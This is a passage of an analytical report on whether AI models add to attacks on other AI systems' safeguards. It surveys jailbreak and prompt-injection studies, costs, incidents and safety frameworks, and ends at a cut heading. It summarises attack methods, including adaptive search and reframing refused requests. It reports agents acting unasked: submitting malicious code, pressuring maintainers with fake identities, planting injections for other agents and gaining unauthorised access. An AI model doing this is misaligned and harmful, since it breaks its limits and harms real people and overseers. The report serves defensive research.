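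Prompt injections that don't adapt have similarly become less effective. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several standard injections and others its researchers designed by hand for each scenario. None succeeded more than 5.6% of the time against GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the paper concludes that attack research is lagging behind defence. Mao and colleagues' agent succeeded in 9% to 41% of cases on the same benchmark, but against other companies' models, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from better attacks rather than weaker targets.

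*SIR* (2026) compares attacks on the same closed models, acting as agents that operate a computer. A hand-written attack succeeded in 16% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, 4% against Opus 4.8 and none against Gemini 3.5 Flash. An automated attacker that applied what it learned on one task to the next had the highest success rate on all three, and its success rate did not fall in the same way on the newer models. This suggests that closed models have become good at recognising familiar attacks, and that newer models reduce an attacker's success less when it can keep doing research.

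*AutoDojo* (2026) used a language model to optimise prompt injections against ten defences. One purpose-built classifier blocked every fixed attack on agents running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of attacks succeeded once they could adapt. Defences built into the system around the model can limit what an agent does even if hostile text fools it, and these were more likely to remain effective.

Monitoring could be a bigger obstacle to this research than the model's resistance. In its run against GPT-5.4 and another well-protected OpenAI model, the *AutoRISE* agent spent a long time at success rates of 1% to 2% and ended with 258 successful jailbreaks. It must have sent thousands of harmful requests that failed, which could easily get an ordinary customer banned. An attacker could avoid this by developing the attack software against open-weight models first, but it would then succeed less often on the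 real target. In *AutoRISE*, the jailbreaks developed on moderately protected models worked only 3% of the time on GPT-5.4.

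## Automated attacks on deployed safeguards

Classifiers and account monitoring can stop an attack that works on a model without them. People and cheap software already attack commercial services that have these safeguards, so a frontier model adds to the threat only if it attacks them more effectively.

### How long people need

The best-documented human effort targeted Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic invited outside red-teamers to attack a prototype, and 183 of them spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by the company's estimate. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined in that test as one that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. But *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of compute to run. The company then built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The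 fall in success rate from 86% to 4.4% comes from that test. In a public challenge in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. For the 2026 successor, Anthropic reports 1,700 hours of red-teaming and one serious vulnerability.

Totals like these can make a defence look stronger than it is. Three thousand hours shared among 183 people is about 16 hours each, which is a different test from weeks of work by a specialist who builds on their own results. In the comparison Davies describes, the UK AI Security Institute's specialists broke both systems, though one took them more than 40 times as long as the other, which had been released six months earlier.

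The comparison covers two systems and one domain, biological misuse, so it doesn't give a general rate of improvement. But it shows how much an attacker model's usefulness depends on the target. If a model let a novice match the Institute's specialists, it would replace seven hours of their work on the newer system and ten minutes on the older one.

### The UK institute's automated attack

Until 2026, people carried out the few known successful attacks on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, sometimes with the help of software. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a fully automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks. The Institute believes it was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack also worked on the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. It needs only the most limited black-box access, in which the attacker sees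 only whether the system blocked an input.

The Institute's paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), contrasts the attack with earlier automated ones, which needed more information about the classifier or a library of existing jailbreaks. Neither the announcement nor the paper's abstract lists a frontier model as a requirement. The attack is an algorithm that a team of researchers invented, so it is one of the alternatives that a frontier model used as an attacker has to outperform.

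A frontier model might still help someone invent the next such algorithm. The agents in *Claudini* improved on published methods, but their targets were open-weight models whose internals they could see. There is no public example of an agent inventing an attack this strong on a closed service.

The attack is also easy to notice, because the classifier flags a great many inputs while the algorithm is running. The paper recommends that developers look for patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) left this attack out of its tests, along with others that adapt to the target, because each one requires a long and expensive search against the live system. Most customers who sent that much flagged traffic could expect a ban, but a ban helps only if it comes before the search succeeds. The speed of the developer's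 monitoring therefore matters as much as the accuracy of its classifier.

The Institute shares its attacks with developers so that they can improve their defences. The result therefore applies to the classifiers as they were when the Institute attacked them, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released new systems since.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

Timm and colleagues, at FAR.AI, took a much simpler approach in July 2026. They collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, public code and online forums, and wrote software that recombines them. The software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer then chose 500 more that they judged likely to work. None of the jailbreaks changed in response to the target's answers.

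The team tested the jailbreaks on 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

| Target | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average spending per jailbreak found at random | Estimated spending to find a first one, by domain |
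|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |

For each of the weaker models, Timm and colleagues give both the average cost per universal jailbreak and an estimate of what a careful attacker would spend to find a first one. They spent roughly $3,700 on using Grok 4.5, which found 63 universal jailbreaks, for an average of $58 each. An attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 resemble each other, so the average understates the cost of finding the first. The estimate multiplies the price of one attempt by the number of attempts needed to test a jailbreak and the number of jailbreaks the attacker would try, with an adjustment for near-duplicates. For Grok 4.5, it comes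 to $102 to $206, depending on the domain.

The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives a price of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. This is probably an average of the first kind, because the more careful estimate for that domain is $206. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

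Even the higher figures cover only the price of using the models. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they exclude labour and the cost of replacing banned accounts. The software's components are public, but somebody has to turn them into a working system. A frontier model that is good at programming might help a novice more with that job than with writing any particular jailbreak, though FAR.AI did not test this.

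The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random tries produce no success, the true success rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000 (with 95% confidence), so an attacker should expect to try at least 330 combinations. Timm and colleagues converted that kind of limit into money. They give the same figure for every model and domain where the search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology, so it reflects the size of the test and can't be used to rank the models that passed. FAR.AI's estimate also applies only to this way of searching and doesn't rule out other cheap methods. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards a month earlier, which led to the model's suspension.

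#### How strict the test was

A jailbreak had to score 75% to count as universal, which was harder than it looks because the automated judge missed many successes. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the judge had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If it missed every kind of success equally often, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

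The absence of biology jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini is weaker evidence of good safeguards than the table suggests, because the judge missed a third of successes in biology. If those misses were uniform, even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67% on average and usually fail. They can't have been that uniform, because the judge also missed 27% of successes in explosives, where the team still found plenty of universal jailbreaks. The judge probably missed mainly the less clear-cut answers.

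The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are more convincing because they hold across all five domains and for the expert's choices. FAR.AI also screened both models at a medium reasoning level, which usually makes a model easier to jailbreak. It found nothing that worked against their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, either. But the hand-checked answers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models contained no successful jailbreaks, so the team couldn't measure how many successes the judge would miss on those models.

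#### What the expert added

The expert did much better than random search where the safeguards were already weak. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert and the random search did well in the same places, and Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise amplified existing weaknesses without uncovering new kinds of weakness.

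The expert found nothing against the two well-defended models, and neither did random selection. But the expert had to choose from a fixed list of techniques, had to spread the choices evenly across the main types, and couldn't adapt to the target's responses. The Institute's specialists have none of these restrictions, which probably explains much of their continued success.

### Adaptive attacks on Claude

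Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested what adaptation adds to an attack. The June 2026 version covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and used three AI judges, one of which approved almost everything. A later revision added Fable 5.1, replaced the panel with five judges from different companies, and required at least four judges to agree. Franco used HackAgent, an open-source red-teaming tool, on 7,826 harmful requests, with an unlocked open-weight Qwen model as the attacker.

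| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over many versions, guided by the target's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | not run |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or wrapping it in a standard role-play, rarely worked. They were tried about 47,000 times on each of two models, and the judges confirmed 80 successes against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. Adaptive attacks succeeded dozens of times more often. In the guided search, more than half of the successes against both Fable models came at the first step, so a little adaptation brought most of the benefit.

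Cisco, which sells AI security products, found in *Proprietary Problems* that attackers gain much more from longer attacks on some models than on others. Across 15 closed models, attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% with single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% over several turns. The rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, but three Amazon models were harder to break over several turns. With reasoning mode on, Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was almost 45 percentage points lower, so customers of the same model can have very different levels of protection.

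Franco's results are consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8. Franco's attacker wrote a new attack for each request, and any that worked counted as a success, while FAR.AI looked for one jailbreak that worked on nearly everything. FAR.AI also tested only requests about weapons and cyberattacks, the areas where developers have invested most. Franco's list includes insults, copyright infringement and bad financial advice as well, which a company may guard against mainly through refusal training.

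The cybersecurity results fit that explanation. The guided search succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests against Opus 4.8 but only 0.6% against Fable 5, which Anthropic released with cybersecurity classifiers. The overall gap between the two models was much smaller. However, Franco did not test the classifiers separately, so the difference could also come from the model's own training.

#### Blank replies

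Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the attempts in the guided search and the one-shot persuasion attack combined, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When Franco excluded the empty replies, the guided search succeeded about equally often against both models (9.7% and 10.1%). Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's apparent robustness to this attack comes from declining to answer.

Leaving out blank replies is sensible when studying the model's judgement, but it makes little difference to an attacker, for whom a blank reply is still a failure. Some of the blanks may also come from a filter around the model, in which case leaving them out removes part of the defence. One-shot persuasion shows a clearer difference between the models, since Fable 5 stayed well ahead of both others with or without the blanks.

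#### A change of attacker

Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 overall. The two types of attack that all three models faced succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. But Franco also changed the attacker between the two rounds, from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to a newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model. A better attacker could account for some of the increase.

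Franco gives several reasons why the target matters more than the attacker. One is that the newer attacker did worse on child-safety requests under guided search, when a stronger attacker should do at least as well. Another is that the gap under guided search vanishes once blanks are excluded, according to Franco, but the paper's figures are 12.1% for Fable 5.1 and 9.7% for Fable 5. The eighteenfold increase under persuasion is hard to attribute to a modest upgrade of the attacker, so Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

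In the first round, in June, a larger Qwen model helped the small attacker by scoring replies to guide its search. In the second round, the 27-billion-parameter attacker did the scoring itself and still broke Fable 5.1's safeguards on 8.75% of requests. A model of that size can run on a single powerful workstation. Every attacker in the study was an open-weight model, so the results don't show whether a frontier model would do better.

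### Newer models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. Among the successors to July's best-defended models, GPT-6.2 Astra helped in 1.4% of chemical and 2.9% of biological attempts, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 5.7% and 6.2%. These are averages per attempt, while FAR.AI counted universal jailbreaks, which work almost every time. A model with no universal jailbreak could still help in 2% of attempts, so Astra's result doesn't mean that it is weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol.

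Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions, so people still supply much of the material for testing the newest models. In the November 2026 round, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. Among the 24 models that Gray Swan ranked, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A model that helped the other three quarters of participants do as well as the successful quarter would give novices real help, even if it never beat the best human contestants.

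Testing a whole service can miss a weakness in one of its safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the model with different safeguards switched on. With all of them on, the model refused every request in a test about evading biological screening. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

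These requests used no jailbreak, so they don't measure how well the model resists attack. But they show why an automated attack on a classifier is serious. On that task, an attacker who got past the early version's classifiers would have reached a model that mostly answered. After the update, the attacker would also have had to jailbreak the model itself.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from attacker models such as GPT-Red are more relevant to this report's question. But customers can't use GPT-Red, so the results don't show how much a criminal would gain by renting a frontier model instead of downloading an open-weight one.

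### How much room is left for a frontier attacker

Frontier models can add little to attacks on safeguards that are already weak. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time, and that a public jailbreak for the previous version worked without changes. A perfect attacker could raise that success rate by at most two percentage points. DeepSeek also publishes the model's weights, so an attacker could remove its refusal training.

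Closed models with weak safeguards leave slightly more room for a frontier model to help. On Grok 4.5, a random search would try about 16 combinations on average to find a universal jailbreak, if each had the same 6.3% chance of working. The expert would need between one and two. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the random search would need about 56 and the expert about two. A frontier model that could choose as well as the expert would save a novice most of the random search, which cost a few hundred dollars at most, but it could hardly improve on the expert.

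An attacker who wants a harmful answer will start with these models. Timm and colleagues warn that people refused by one model can try another. Breaking the best-defended models is worth the trouble only if they can do something the others can't. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones, so that advantage is short-lived. In a prompt injection attack, however, the attacker can't choose which model the victim uses.

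The evidence is thinnest for well-protected models, where a frontier attacker could matter most. Random search found no universal jailbreak for them. Franco's small open-weight attacker got individual requests past the safeguards, mostly outside the most heavily protected areas. The Institute's algorithm succeeded against strong classifiers and, as far as its published description shows, did not use a frontier model. None of these studies compared a frontier attacker with an open-weight one on the same protected service. The *AutoRISE* agent, which ran on a closed frontier model, had some success against GPT-5.4, but Gautam and colleagues didn't run the agent on an open-weight model against that target.

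A proper comparison would need to keep account bans on, because an attacker that needs 50 failed requests is much more likely to finish before being banned than one that needs 50,000. A frontier model might therefore help most by reducing the number of failed attempts, a benefit that would not show up in a success rate measured over unlimited attempts. Developers could run this test on their own services, and outside evaluators could run it with the kind of access OpenAI gave SecureBio. That access included versions of the model with particular safeguards turned off, which would let evaluators see which layer had failed.

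## Reported cases outside planned attack studies

Real cases can show whether anyone uses AI models to attack other AI systems' safeguards, and whether it works, but they have no control groups, so they don't provide a measure of uplift. The best-known case of 2026 is the bypass that took Claude Fable 5 offline, but published accounts of it describe human researchers and mention no attacker model.

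### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called the administration that evening or the next morning. On June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

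The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving details of the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow and argues that recalling models over such findings would halt new releases across the industry.

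Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report on the bypass after Anthropic shared it with her. She says Anthropic isn't paying her. According to her description, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the researchers asked Fable 5 for a security review of code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but it helped when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output into test scripts through what Moussouris calls a "multistep and manual process". She thinks the model was doing what defenders need it to do.

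Anthropic later tested weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were among those that found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight less capable models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do that too. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos-class models. This comparison can't establish that by itself, because flaws that are already known or planted are an easy test, and the results don't show what the technique would have produced on harder code.

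Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon and other companies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1.

Anthropic, Axios, Nolan and Moussouris don't mention an AI tool helping to find the bypass, and a person could easily have thought of it unaided. Moussouris uses "manual" to describe the later steps, so that word doesn't show how the researchers found a request that worked. An Amazon spokesperson said that the company doesn't share details of its discussions with governments.

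It is also unclear whether anyone used the bypass maliciously. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of doing so. Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

### Pliny the Liberator's multi-agent claim

Mozilla's AI security programme, 0DIN, blames the suspension on a different jailbreak, which a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had publicised a few days earlier. Anthropic and Axios, which were much closer to the events, both trace the suspension to Amazon's report. Pliny's claim is still more relevant here than Amazon's report, because he says AI agents were involved in the attack.

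SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents together to get past Fable 5's restrictions shortly after its launch. Pliny posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and of what was supposedly the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). SecurityWeek offers only Pliny's word that AI agents took part in the attack, and it doesn't identify the models that acted as agents or say how much of the work Pliny did by hand.

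Anthropic denies that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company told SecurityWeek that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a known weakness of nearly all language models, while the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses kept working. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the posted answers, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The answers Fable 5 did not produce may have come from Opus 4.8, the weaker model to which it hands sensitive requests, though Anthropic did not give that explanation.

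Both accounts could be largely true. Pliny may have beaten the refusal training, which is a jailbreak by most definitions, without getting anything past the classifiers. Anthropic also says that a wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had defeated its safeguards to get dangerous content. The company is judging its own product, and its review could have missed attacks that its methods can't detect, but Pliny's screenshots don't contradict the finding. The screenshots also don't show that the agents were necessary. Pliny was already known for jailbreaks, and nobody has compared the multi-agent attack with what Pliny could have done alone.

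0DIN found that Fable 5 could be jailbroken without a new attack. When it ran known jailbreaks against Anthropic's models, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum. FAR.AI tested for a universal jailbreak, a much stricter standard, and found none for Fable 5 in July.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

An attack on public software projects was closer to ordinary crime. Over about ten days from February 21, 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw looked for projects whose automated build-and-test jobs it could hijack. StepSecurity, the company that disclosed the campaign, reports that the account described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. The model's identity is therefore the attacker's own claim. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) calls the account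 "autonomous or semi-autonomous", which leaves open how much a person directed it.

InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that the bot ran its own code on several targets and stole credentials. Cohen confirms that it did so in three projects, while a summary on the news site daily.dev gives the number as five of seven. In the worst case, the attacker deleted 178 releases of the security tool Trivy.

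Most of this was conventional hacking, but the bot also targeted AI systems. Datadog, a monitoring company that found malicious contributions in two of its own public repositories, describes the bot as an agent designed to target both ordinary workflows and ones that use language models. According to the daily.dev summary, the bot attempted prompt injection by altering an instruction file that the coding assistant Claude Code reads, and Claude detected the attack immediately.

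If the account described itself accurately, one Claude model tried to hijack another and failed, while the same bot succeeded against ordinary software. The failure is weak evidence about the attacker model's skill, because a person would probably have failed on a single try as well. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, more than nine out of ten human attempts failed against even the most vulnerable model.

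### An agent that tried prompt injection unasked

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. The Institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models between July 25 and 28. The agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, the Institute had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers. The Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 in nine of its 43 runs and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

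In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent found a real open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code disguised as a bug fix, then used invented identities to press the maintainers to accept it. It also tried to recruit other people's AI tools. The Institute's technical report, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), states that the agent "planned a prompt injection to compromise other coding agents". A diagram in the same report shows that it hid instructions for such agents in a public bug report. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes the intended targets as AI assistants that might review the agent's code.

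There is no report that any AI tool obeyed the malicious instructions. The Institute calls the most serious attempts unsuccessful and found no resulting harm. Socket's *UK Cyber Test* reports that a GitHub user noticed the instructions, ran the code inside an isolated container and warned the maintainer. The agent briefly gained access to that container, but only because the user was suspicious and had chosen to test the code there.

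In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent publicly posted its account details for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Because of their shared task, this was cooperation, and no safeguard against injection failed.

These events show what the model was inclined to do. Nobody had asked the agent to attack another AI system, and Mythos 5 came up with prompt injection by itself, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the attacker in the medical-chatbot study, wrote fewer than half of its final messages and refused the rest. The settings were very different, though. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had led Mythos 5 to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompts are only part of the explanation, since the Institute saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed. Mythos 5 was also working on a hacking task. "You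 ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The events don't measure uplift, because nobody knows how many AI tools read the planted instructions, or whether a weaker model's version would have worked as well.

In a follow-up investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation, and their results suggest that the inclination is more general. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. An agent could therefore attack somebody's AI assistant without its user wanting it to, and a study that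 counts only malicious users would miss such attacks.

### Why so few cases come to light

If a criminal uses one company's model to write jailbreaks for another company's model, the first company sees requests for persuasive text and the second sees attempted jailbreaks, which may look much the same whether a person or a model wrote them. Neither company can tell what happened unless they compare records, which they can't do if the attacker instead used an unlocked open-weight model. A successful jailbreak also has no immediate victim to complain, because the harmful answer goes to the person who wanted it.

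Developers publish threat reports about misuse, but these can cover only what a company has noticed and decided to disclose. Companies need data to notice misuse. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can study jailbreaks, and admits that the policy harms its relations with customers. An attack discovered months later may still be impossible to reconstruct.

Organisations with complete records have also missed incidents. The Institute's agents had been active since July 25, and its security team noticed on July 28 only because one of them was sending data through the anonymity network Tor. The Institute has since scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company reviewed its own transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own,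 and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A business whose AI assistant reads a malicious email is unlikely to keep such complete records.

Companies do not always disclose the vulnerabilities that researchers report to them. The researcher Aonan Guan hijacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft with prompt injections, according to another daily.dev summary. The companies paid him bounties, $100 in Anthropic's case, but none published an advisory. Guan's work was research, but customers on older versions would have had no warning of it or of a criminal attack.

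A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much these gaps matter. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks in which one model helps to defeat another's safeguards. If targets notice 10% of them, investigators recognise a model's part in 5% of those, and companies publish 20% of the recognised cases, the expected number of public reports is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, with a 37% chance of none. With rates of 50%, 50% and 40%, ten attacks would also produce one report on average. Unless the rates are known, a single published case is therefore about as consistent with ten attacks as with a thousand.

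The lack of reports is better evidence against large, destructive campaigns, which are hard to hide, than against quiet jailbreaking for private use. Hackerbot-claw worked in public and drew attention within days. Private jailbreaking could be common or rare, and we can't tell which from the public cases. Anthropic now runs a programme on the bug-reporting site HackerOne for possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. If Anthropic asked everyone who submits a jailbreak which AI models they had used, and published the totals, these would at least show how often skilled jailbreakers rely on AI models.

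## What safety frameworks, severity scales and laws cover

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections a model needs once it has them. Developers call the level of ability that requires stronger protections a capability threshold. No major framework has a threshold for breaking another AI system's safeguards. The frameworks often mention jailbreaking, but as an attack that a developer's own safeguards have to withstand.

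Gaps in companies' safety frameworks can carry over into law. These frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI.

### Capability thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are voluntary. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The last column of the table is an inference from each document's list of risks, since none of the documents names this ability as a separate risk.

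| Document | Version | Listed risks | Closest match for breaking AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; novel types; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Automated research |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | 2, April 15, 2025 | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cybersecurity |
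| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Undated | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Cyberattacks or loss of control |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3, September 2025 | The same weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | Cyberattacks |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | The same four as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Cyberattacks or loss of control |

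Anthropic's threshold for automated research is far too high to catch a model's ability to do attack research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the rate of progress in the field. The agents in *Claudini* improved on published attack methods while still needing people to stop them from gaming the score, so a model can evidently be good at attack research long before it can replace a company's whole research staff.

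Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, but the company still restricts models because of their cyber capabilities. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says that Anthropic withheld the model from general release largely because of those capabilities, though the policy did not require it to. Anthropic also had outside groups test the model for cyber risks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and weapons, the same four areas as in the EU code.

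OpenAI has a cyber threshold with two levels, and in September 2026 it rated Astra as the first model to reach the higher one, Critical. OpenAI says a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A prompt injection that hijacks a company's coding agent might count as exploiting such a flaw. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison probably wouldn't count as a cyberattack, because it doesn't break into anything.

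The choice of category would affect which safeguards apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, notes that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. It also criticises OpenAI for not specifying what it would do about Critical capabilities.

OpenAI may soon replace version 2 of its framework. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's new safety practices as still in progress.

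#### "Undermining Safeguards"

OpenAI's 2025 update lists "Undermining Safeguards" as a research category, meaning it could pose risks of severe harm but doesn't yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI is developing threat models and tests for these categories. The entry probably refers to safeguards on the model itself, not on other AI systems, because the other entries are mostly ways a model could slip out of its developer's control. They include sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), autonomous replication and long-range autonomy.

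In the same update, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework. It now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. If Panfilov and colleagues are right that good attackers rely on persuasion, OpenAI's voluntary framework has no threshold for one of the most important jailbreaking skills.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, which excludes manipulating a chatbot. The framework's tiers for loss of control are more relevant. At the second of three tiers, a model can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning, and can exploit gaps in monitoring if it has an incentive to. A model that can evade its own monitors could probably evade another company's in a similar way. OpenAI describes most of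 these tiers as exploratory.

#### Tests that come close

Developers already measure a related skill, evading safeguards, but they treat it as a question of alignment. The system card for Mythos Preview has a section on this skill that includes SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden harmful task while a second model monitors it. The system card for GPT-6 Astra devotes about a dozen pages to monitor evasion. OpenAI put its jailbreak and prompt-injection tests, in which Astra is the target, in a separate chapter on robustness.

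In the evasion tests, a model does compete with another AI system that guards against it, but the tests measure how well the model hides its own actions. A jailbreaker needs a message that gets a forbidden request past a classifier and persuades the model behind it to answer. A model could be good at hiding its actions but poor at writing such messages, or the reverse, so its evasion scores are at best indirect evidence of how much it would help a jailbreaker.

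### What the documents assume about attackers

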